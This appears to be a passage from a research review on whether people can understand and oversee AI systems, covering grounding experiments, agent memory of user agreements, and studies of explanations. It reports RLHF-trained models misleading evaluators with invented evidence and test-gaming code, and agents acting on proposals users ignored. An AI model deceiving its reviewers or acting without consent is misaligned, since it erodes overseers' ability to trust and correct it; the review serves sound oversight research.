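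When a person directed GPT-4.1 without seeing the board, the model asked for clarification less often and the person corrected it less often than in pairs with a shared view. Most messages accepted what the other partner had said. The researchers had expected more questions and corrections without a shared view, because human pairs in earlier experiments talked more to make up for losing it.

In one exchange without a shared view, the model was the Helper and told a participant to put a beige tile in the top right corner. The participant asked, "is that right?" The model replied, "I can't see your current progress", and went on to the next tile, treating the question as a sign to continue. The question had given it a chance to make a repair, either by describing the beige tile again or by asking the participant what they had placed.

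Such a pair can look successful in a transcript. In the original tangram task, matchers also asked fewer questions over time, because they and the directors had agreed on names. In the puzzle without a shared view, the conversation was smooth because neither partner found the mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking for clarification because the model did nothing useful with their requests. So a manager who sees few questions in a reviewer's chats with a coding agent can't tell whether the reviewer understands the agent or has given up asking.

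Corrections also did not carry over from one puzzle to the next. One participant told the model to place a cream tile and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same tile unrotated, and the participant had to ask again. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. It kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people started using the tile numbers it had introduced.

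The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs did the same puzzles for comparison. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, an old model released in April 2025.

### Matching tasks with newer models

Two other experiments used newer models and did include human pairs. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a director described 12 baskets to a matcher, who had to put them in the right order. They did this four times and could chat freely. The researchers compared 89 pairs, with a person or GPT-5.2 in either role. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten tangrams and GPT-5. The partners took turns describing a figure, and the matcher chose one without asking questions. Both then learned whether the choice was right.

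| Pair | Baskets correctly placed, first to last round | Tangrams correctly chosen, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% |
| Two copies of the model | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| A person and a model | Model directing: 85% at first, then falling by about 15 points a round. Person directing: lowest of all at first, with no improvement | 54% to about 70% |

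Mixed pairs did worse than human pairs in both experiments. Pairs in which a model directed a person are most relevant to oversight, because an overseer also has to work out what a model's words refer to. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some matchers asked it to clarify, found that this didn't help and stopped asking.

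Part of the decline probably comes from how the researchers ran the model. They turned off its reasoning to keep the chat quick, and it could not look back at the pictures from earlier rounds. When a later experiment, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), restored those pictures, pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 stayed accurate over five rounds. This experiment included no people, however. As the near-perfect scores of the tangram models show, such accuracy may mean little for a human partner, because two copies of a model tend to describe and interpret a picture in the same way.

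In the later experiment, GPT-5.5 pairs told to be informative but concise still used an average of 710 words per round. When explicitly told to shorten descriptions and reuse earlier wording, pairs used about three quarters fewer words and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round. The two sets of instructions differed in other ways too, so the order to be brief may not explain the whole change. These models shortened their descriptions because they were instructed to, whereas people do so when their partner shows that a shorter description will do.

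In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 write more like a person by telling it to use brief comparisons such as "leaping dancer". Its messages became as short as people's, and its partners rated it as more helpful and adaptable than the standard version. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. The style seems to have improved people's impression of their partner more than it improved their understanding.

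Shared wording is also weak evidence of common ground. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with 42 human pairs who had described tangrams to each other. They then made artificial pairs by matching players from different pairs who were describing the same figure. Real human partners shared more words than artificial ones because they had worked out names for the figures together. The models shared about as many words in artificial pairs as in real ones. If an agent and a reviewer both write "idempotent retry" (a programmers' term for a repeat that has no further effect), they may only be using the usual phrase.

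Training may reduce some of these problems. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that models trained both to be understood and to keep messages short learned to drop unnecessary details as a game went on. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of people doing this improved, but still formed shared names less well than people do.

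*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these experiments with human partners. The model and a person each had a figure in a maze, and the model decided at each turn which of them should move. It always began with its own figure when its route was shorter or equally long, and turned to the person in 82.5% of games in which the person's route was shorter. This shows good judgment about dividing work, but the task did not test mutual understanding, because the model could see the whole maze and needed no information from the person. The four human players also co-wrote the paper.

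### When the model is unsure what a person means

A model can prevent some misunderstandings by saying when it is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), by the team behind the tile puzzle, studied whether models do this and whether it helps people. The team took recorded moments when a human Helper had told the model to place a tile, and gave them to each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

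To measure uncertainty, they separately asked each model to divide its belief among the 24 tiles. If *p_i* is the probability it gives to tile *i*, its uncertainty is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*

This is 0 if the model assigns all its probability to one tile, 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two, and 3.18 if it splits it equally among all 24.

The models' uncertainty rose when instructions became vaguer, as it should. Between a full description with the tile's number and "Place the next piece", entropy, the measure of uncertainty, rose from 1.29 to 2.77 and errors rose from 0% to 77%. But when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added similar tiles to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% while entropy barely changed. The models often shifted probability to one of the similar tiles instead of spreading it among them, so they were wrong with almost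 the same confidence.

A request to stop the shop's double charges is ambiguous in this way. An agent may assume it means only charges the software repeats, missing that it could also cover those caused by customers pressing the button twice.

The models seldom said so when they were unsure. Working from pictures of the tiles, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of the moments, GPT-5 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%. GPT-5 directed its questions fairly well, asking in 22% of the moments when the original Worker had chosen the wrong tile and 11% of those when the Worker had chosen the right one. GPT-5.5 showed no such difference. Each test replayed a single moment, so the results can't show whether an answer would have led the model to the right tile.

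The researchers then tested what people need from the model. They showed 210 participants recorded moves by GPT-4.1, about 36% of which were correct. Each participant took the Helper's point of view and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The moves were the same for everyone, but the model's messages or the view of the board differed:

| What participants received | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
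|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen tile | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus doubt expressed when the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. These messages often repeated the Helper's own vague words, so people couldn't tell from them which tile the model had chosen. A precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had meant. In the payment case, "I've fixed the double charges" only repeats the request, but if the message is "I've changed what happens when the bank replies late", the developer who assigned the task could notice that the fix doesn't cover double presses.

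When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which moves to mark as doubtful, participants' results came close to those of people who could see the board. But a real system doesn't have those answers. When the researchers used the model's entropy instead, 13 of the 42 moves they marked as doubtful were correct. The misplaced doubt still influenced participants, who accepted only 49% of those 13 moves, compared with 87% when they saw the description alone.

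Although participants' doubts were well placed, only about half of the moves they accepted would have been correct at the rates in the table. Participants judged recordings, so they could say they would ask a question but never received an answer. The experiment therefore shows how a message affects a person's first decision, but not whether the pair would have reached an understanding afterwards.

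### Whether agreements survive in a model's memory

People and models may need to return to an agreement weeks after reaching it. Many AI agents store a compressed record of earlier conversations to consult later. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such records preserve the difference between what an assistant proposed and what the user accepted.

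In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and changes the subject in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and tested each with five versions of the conversation. In four of them, the user accepted the proposal, ignored it, later revised it, or limited it to certain situations. In the fifth, the assistant never made the proposal.

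Their main score is the share of matched cases in which the agent both acts on the accepted proposal and asks about the ignored one. An agent that always acts, or always asks, scores zero. Across four models and four memory systems, no combination scored above 0.23. Models with access to the full conversation could read the user's response but usually failed to act on it, scoring from 0.03 to 0.14.

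Better memory for what was said can make an agent more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to one memory system, the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out rose from 26% to 53%. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored ignored proposals, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

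A coding agent could turn a reviewer's silence into a rule in the same way. Suppose the payment agent ends its explanation by proposing to skip the slow bank simulation for small future changes. The reviewer approves the fix and doesn't mention the proposal. If the agent's memory then lists "team skips bank simulation for small changes", the entry will look like a colleague's decision to a later reviewer who checks it.

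Explicitly recording which proposals have been accepted helps. With its reasoning turned on, one model scored 0.16 when it had the whole conversation and 0.73 when it had a list of proposals marked as accepted or not. Chen and colleagues built a practical version that keeps such a list, notes who proposed each arrangement and where it applies, and checks the list before any consequential action. With one model and memory system, this raised the score from 0.21 to 0.51 and cut unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%, though the agent still got about half of the matched cases wrong.

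The conversations were artificial, and the models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-5.4-mini, so stronger models may do better. Agreement is also less clear in real chats. In one collection, users accepted 41.3% of assistants' proposals only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they agreed, and ignored another 24.3%. The agents responded in much the same way whether a proposal was implicitly accepted or ignored.

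### Agreement about objects and agreement about reasons

All of these tasks concern something that both partners could in principle point to, such as a tile, a basket or an arrangement for future emails. Much of an overseer's work is similar. The payment reviewer needs to know which charges the agent means, which file it changed and what the team has agreed. The experiments give good reason to check these points, especially when the conversation has gone smoothly. One way to do so, suggested by the tile puzzle, is to let the reviewer see the effects of a change on a test system, which gives them something like the Helper's view of the board.

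A model's reasons are harder to check because the reviewer has no target pattern to compare them with. A reviewer and an agent can establish a false account of how the agent found its fix as common ground, and an accurate memory would then preserve that account for months. The tasks also give both partners the same goal and reward neither for misleading the other, so they can't show what happens when a model has a reason to conceal something.

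Most participants also built a pattern with the model, whereas an overseer would judge its finished work. The 210 people who accepted or rejected recorded moves had the role closest to an overseer's. They relied too much on the model even for a question as simple as which tile it had picked up, but they had no expertise in the task and nothing to lose by accepting a wrong move.

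## Experiments on one-shot AI explanations

Researchers have tested what people gain from one-shot explanations, usually by comparing people who read an explanation with people who saw only the AI's answer. The most useful experiments measured both how well people felt they understood and how well they did when tested, because only such experiments can show whether the two rise together.

### Early tests of computed explanations

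Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave simulation tests to 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students took a pre-test before seeing any explanations. One model labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Algorithms generated five kinds of explanation. One, called LIME, lists the words or facts that pushed a prediction up or down. Another shows a similar case the model has learned from.

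Only two results were clearly positive across 2,166 responses. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, from 71%. Similar cases raised it by about 10 points, from 63%, when students predicted the effect of altering an input. A package that combined four kinds of explanation had no clear effect, although students rated it among the best. The estimates had a margin of error of around nine points, so the study may have missed smaller benefits. With 20 comparisons, one of the two positive results could be luck.

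Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings barely predicted whether an explanation had worked. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

A year later, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth, which psychologists had found with zips and flush toilets, in people who read AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw an AI's estimates of the risk that borrowers would default. The explanation coloured each fact about a borrower by its effect on the estimate. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by seven points. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 worked online alone.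 Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates only | 4.33 | Not included |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Online participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight predictions right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. That gives a chance-corrected score of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect. Supervised participants scored only slightly higher, at 0.16. The online participants rated their own understanding higher after reading explanations, but after seeing their results, they rated it lower than they had before reading any.

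Taking the test barely changed the ratings. People noticed how little they could predict only after they saw the right answers. Writing an account of the AI lowered ratings among supervised participants, who spent about 11 minutes on it, but not reliably among online participants, who spent about seven. A company that asks reviewers to predict what a change will do should therefore show them the actual result afterwards.

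Everyone who took Chromik and colleagues' test had seen the explanations, so the scores can't show how much people learned from them. Participants could also load more borrowers or invent one and see the AI's estimate, so the display wasn't purely one-shot. They scored close to chance even though they had more control than the reader of a written report usually has.

### Judging exam answers with five kinds of help

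Overseers of current language models read prose more often than coloured tables. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared the main kinds of prose explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026). They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose developer publishes its reasoning text, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

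The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning text;
- the answer with a summary of that text by another model, GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer with a one-sided argument that it was correct;
- the answer with arguments for and against it.

A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, it received the problem and R1's answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. It was not given R1's reasoning.

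Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. Someone who accepts all eight has a false trust of 50%, and someone who flips a coin also averages 50%. The table gives the results and the share of explanations that participants said helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

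| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | Not asked |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

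Palod and colleagues' main claim is that reasoning text and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with giving no explanation. Their figures contradict this, because false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute that high figure to participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to conditions at random, so participants in the other four conditions should have known about as little.

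Part of the confusion comes from using false trust as the measure. With one-sided arguments, people accepted more wrong answers than with no explanation (58% against 54%), but false trust fell because they also accepted many more right answers. False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment but the AI erred only 5% of the time, false trust with one-sided arguments would be about 4%. An overseer's job is to stop wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers that people accept is more informative.

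On that measure, the differences are too small to trust. Each condition has about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so each percentage has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of about five points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

Compared with the answer alone, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, and arguments for and against lowered it by seven. The standard error for a difference between two conditions is about seven points, so chance could easily produce either result. Even the 11-point gap between the two kinds of argument is only about 1.6 standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made four of these judgments and some people accept answers more readily than others. The paper's results section reports these differences without caveats or a statistical test.

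Arguments for and against an answer led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. Summaries did too, by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues describe the arguments as the only help that did both. The two-sided format may still be worth testing in a larger experiment. In the paper's example, though, the case against a correct answer lists possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, with no evidence that R1 made them. If an agent's description always ends with such generic doubts, reviewers may learn to skip them.

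The increase in acceptance of right answers has somewhat better support. Acceptance rose by about 15 points with reasoning text and 14 with one-sided arguments, each slightly more than two standard errors. This is tentative evidence against the claim that explanations merely persuade. Participants who saw reasoning text accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so the text may have given them some useful information. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as participants who read both sides, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. None of these groups did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

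When participants knew the solution to a problem before they saw the AI's answer, those who received no explanation did best, judging 80% of the answers correctly. People who can verify an answer may therefore need no explanation, though these groups were small.

### Reasoning text feels less helpful than a separate argument

The ratings of helpfulness differed far more than the judgments did. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning texts. This gap would be about twice its standard error even if each participant had given the same reply for all eight problems, which would leave only 25 independent replies per condition.

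This result is a problem for judging explanations by asking readers. DeepSeek V3 had no information about how R1 reached its answers, but participants considered its accounts of that process the best. They found the reasoning text that R1 produced on the way to its answer the least helpful. Readers can therefore feel that they understand how a model works after reading a text written without information about how it does.

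Participants were more likely to accept an answer when they found the reasoning text helpful, but their judgments were less accurate. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time when they found the text helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. Since participants judged the answer before rating the explanation, some may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer. With arguments for and against, participants who found the explanation helpful judged correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those who didn't.

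An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found a similar dislike of raw reasoning text. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people five questions about which events happened at the same time, each with a set of facts, an answer and one of four kinds of reasoning:

| Kind of text | "I could follow each step" (1 to 5) | Mental demand |
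|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning text | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that text | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Steps generated by an algorithm and checked as correct | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. R1's reasoning text gave the best results for three of them, although people found it the hardest to follow. They conclude that developers should write separate explanations for users instead of expecting the same text to both train models and explain answers.

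Their ratings can't show whether users would understand those explanations better, because nobody had to predict or judge anything. One item, which the paper classes as "faithfulness", asked whether the reasoning was consistent with the supplied facts, and an invented account of the model's process could easily meet that standard. Developers who follow the advice may therefore produce text that feels clearer without knowing whether it informs anyone. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated summaries as more helpful than the full reasoning text but judged slightly fewer answers correctly with them, though the difference in accuracy was well within chance.

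### How felt understanding turns into trust

A feeling of understanding matters for oversight if it makes people trust the AI more. In November 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel measured both in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They showed 128 people seven charts that explained an AI's predictions, such as a picture of a circuit board with the suspicious area highlighted. Everyone saw each chart once by itself and once beside an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the AI that made the predictions worked, and that they trusted its prediction.

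With the text, felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers then estimated how much of the increase in trust went along with the increase in felt understanding. They split the total effect on trust, *c*, into two parts:

*c* = *a* × *b* + *c′*

Here *a* is the effect of the text on felt understanding, *b* is the increase in trust that goes with one more point of felt understanding, and *c′* is the rest of the text's effect on trust. The total effect on trust was 0.255 points (0.351 × 0.682 + 0.016). Felt understanding accounted for 0.239 points, or nearly all of it.

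That doesn't prove that feeling informed caused people to trust the AI. The experiment varied the text, not people's understanding, and the same person gave both ratings for each chart, so someone who liked a page may have marked both higher. The texts also offered reasons for trust that had nothing to do with reading the chart. The researchers had instructed the model to mention any known improvements in accuracy, and participants read in the circuit board text that such highlighting had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That scenario produced one of the largest increases in trust, but trust also rose in the other six, so this can be only part of the explanation.

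Truss and colleagues did not test what participants understood, or whether they trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones. Their results and those of Chromik and colleagues are concerning together, because an explanation can raise felt understanding in people who can barely predict the AI, and the people whose felt understanding rises tend to be those whose trust rises too. The payment reviewer who reads a clear description and feels they now understand how the AI works may then check less.

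### Better decisions without better predictions

Some one-shot explanations improve performance. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to give another result. For example, if an AI values a house at €400,000, a point counterfactual might be that it would have predicted €350,000 if the living area were 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres, which shows the reader more about where the AI's estimate changes.

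The researchers divided 236 online participants into four groups, who received interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals, scores for the importance of each fact about the house, or no explanation. Each person worked through three blocks:

1. For 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For 20 more, they saw only the facts about the house, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
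3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves.

In the first block, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people without explanations (*p* < 0.05). The other two groups did not differ reliably from the group without explanations. In the second block, no group was better than another at estimating the price or the AI's prediction. In the third block, the interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations did, except when the researchers hid some of the facts about the house.

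Röber and colleagues interpret the first result as better understanding of the model, with limited transfer to the second block. But only the second block tested simulation, and it showed no benefit. In the first, participants could see the AI's prediction and could have reduced their errors just by staying closer to it. That explanation fits the third block, in which the interval group relied on the AI more. Relying on it was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether people with interval counterfactuals would have noticed a bad prediction. The paper's claim that intervals are better than the other explanations is also too strong, because direct comparisons between kinds of explanation found no significant difference.

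Counterfactuals may also help people who don't find them clear. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than explanations that weighted each fact about the applicant, but people with counterfactuals made more accurate decisions in an analysis the researchers had not planned. In the planned analysis, weighted facts had no reliable benefit, and the benefit of counterfactuals narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.01 (*p* = 0.0149).

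The benefit of counterfactuals is therefore uncertain, but it is another reason not to choose explanations by how clear they feel. A list of weighted facts is easy to read but leaves the reader to work out what follows, while a counterfactual takes more effort but states a consequence directly. For the payment change, a counterfactual could state the limit of the fix so that the reviewer doesn't have to infer it: "If the customer presses 'pay' a second time, the new charge gets a new number and the bank will accept it."

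The AI's stated confidence did clearly influence Cau and Spano's participants. High confidence made the odds that they followed the AI's prediction about 3.4 times as high, and made the decision feel less demanding.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Palod and colleagues suspect that the one-sided arguments felt so helpful because developers train language models to satisfy users, though their experiment didn't test this. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If raters miss some mistakes, an answer with hidden mistakes can score as well as a correct one.

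Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure this with two small models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run with their own test cases.

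Training the models raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 9 percentage points for the questions and 14 for the programs, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training. For programs, the share of wrong outputs accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained question model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. During training, its reward depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose to imitate the simple checks that people tend to write.

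These figures became well known, but the question experiment has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran part of the work. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they report that the program cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had an answer in the remaining text. The reward model was never given the story. Because the trained model could seldom find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, training could improve only how convincing the arguments sounded.

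When Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both, and switched to a newer model that could read them, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy falls did not return. The cuts alone therefore don't explain the first result, which seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

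The check covered only one of the two versions of the question task and used no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would accept more of the corrected model's remaining mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also found that the program cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the programming experiment. They agree that training on human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they say developers have already seen the effect in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how large the effect is in ordinary training.

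A reward model that never sees the story has the same fault as a reviewer who reads only the description of a code change. Both can judge whether an account sounds right, but neither can check it against what it describes. If a company trained its coding agent on approvals from such reviewers, it would reward good descriptions and might get little improvement in the code. Approvals from reviewers who had run the payment change on a test system and counted the charges would reward the agent for getting the charges right.

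## Experiments comparing interactive with one-shot explanations

Several research teams have tested whether people do better with interactive explanations than with one-shot ones. Their results conflict, partly because they use "interactive" for four quite different things. In the payment case, these would be:

- Stepping through: the reviewer clicks through the agent's explanation one step at a time, or opens a step to see more detail.
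- Set questions: the reviewer chooses from a fixed list, such as "Which files changed?" or "What happens if the bank replies late?"
- Open conversation: the reviewer types any question, and the agent answers it.
- Correction of misreadings: the agent also looks for signs that the reviewer has misunderstood, and explains the mistake.

Dialogue theory predicts that interaction helps because people exchange evidence of understanding. Reviewers who step through an explanation or choose from set questions can decide what to read, but the system doesn't use what their clicks reveal. In an open conversation, a reviewer's question can reveal a misunderstanding, but the AI may answer without noticing it. Only correcting misreadings includes the checks on understanding that, according to the theory, make interaction useful.

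### Stepping through an explanation

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check written solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format: plain text, text split into steps with buttons to move between them, a layout resembling a short computer program, or a graph linking each quantity to the calculation that produced it. Students said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

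| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program layout | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students given any of the interactive formats did reliably better than students given plain text, both at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step. The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for all three measures, which is almost certainly a mistake. However, its separate comparisons between formats support the two results on accuracy.

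Stepping through the solution may not have caused the improvement. The interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour, while the plain text did none of these. Students did about as well with the program layout as with the stepped text, even though the program layout didn't reveal steps one at a time. A static page with the same layout, summary and colours might have worked equally well, but no group received one.

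Another problem is that nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format, and a format that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. If students had called an extra 15% of the correct solutions and an extra 15% of the faulty ones wrong, their accuracy would have risen by 12 points (0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15), which equals the gap between plain text and the graph.

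Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because a student who only suspects an error still has to work out which of the four to seven steps is wrong. The graph's advantage on that measure was 19 points. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little information about false alarms.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the much longer reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1. A second language model sorts the text into phases and summarises each one, and readers can click on a summary to see the original wording. In a test with 18 people, readers understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort with either of two such displays than with the raw text. Here too, the summaries may have helped more than the clicking. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning text matches the process that produced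 the answer.

More control over an explanation doesn't always help. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people explanations of how a program identified birds in photographs. In the interactive versions, participants could hide less important details with a slider, point at the picture to see the names of body parts, or edit the bird, such as by changing its wing colour, and watch the explanation change. They did not rate their understanding of the program reliably higher with any of these versions than with a static explanation. Half found editing overwhelming because one edit could change several parts of the explanation at once. But six participants used editing to work out what they had misread in a static explanation, because the program's response showed them whether their reading was right.

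### Choosing from set questions

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, compared interactive and static explanations with the same available content. Participants learned about a program that predicts from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group received a static report with all the explanations. The other clicked on questions in a list, such as what would happen if one detail changed, and read each answer in a chat window. Before this learning phase, all participants guessed the incomes of ten people. Afterwards, they took a simulation test, predicting the program's output for the same ten people.

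The groups did about equally well at the start, but the group with set questions did better on the final test (*p* = 0.004). The paper's test statistic, *U*, gives an idea of the size of this difference. With 54 people in the report group and 53 in the question group, there are 2,862 ways to pair one person from each. The chance that the person from the question group has the higher score is

1 − *U*/(54 × 53) = 1 − 998/2862 ≈ 0.65

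If the type of explanation made no difference, this would be 0.50. The published *p* value matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.007, which is still fairly strong evidence.

The groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood or how confident they were. They also did equally well on predictions they made during training, right after each set of explanations. This second result is harder to explain if choosing questions helps people understand.

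The exclusions are a more serious concern. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. Participants had to finish the study, pass an attention check and not rush, which are routine requirements. But the researchers also removed people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a detail filled with random values that the explanations always ranked as least important. These people may not have been paying attention, or they may have tried to learn how the program worked and failed, which is the kind of failure the study set out to measure.

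This rule could also have affected the groups differently. The static report told everyone that the detail was unimportant, but people in the question group learned this only if they asked a question that revealed it. If those who asked little were more likely to cite the detail, the rule removed more weak learners from the question group and raised its average. A second analysis of everyone who finished would show how much this matters.

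Within the question group, people who asked more about individual details tended to score higher on the final test (*r* = 0.51), but this may only be because diligent people ask more questions. The highest scorers made particular use of the question about changing one detail, yet both they and the lowest scorers rated its answers the least useful. A company that used such ratings to decide which questions its reviewers could ask might therefore drop a helpful one.

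### Interactive explanations and overreliance

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied how people decide whether to follow an AI's advice, rather than how well they predict its output. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right about seven of the ten, and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. Another could open five kinds of explanation in a dashboard, and two more got the same kinds of explanation through a chat. In one chat, people used buttons and menus to choose from set questions, and in the other, GPT-4 answered any question they typed.

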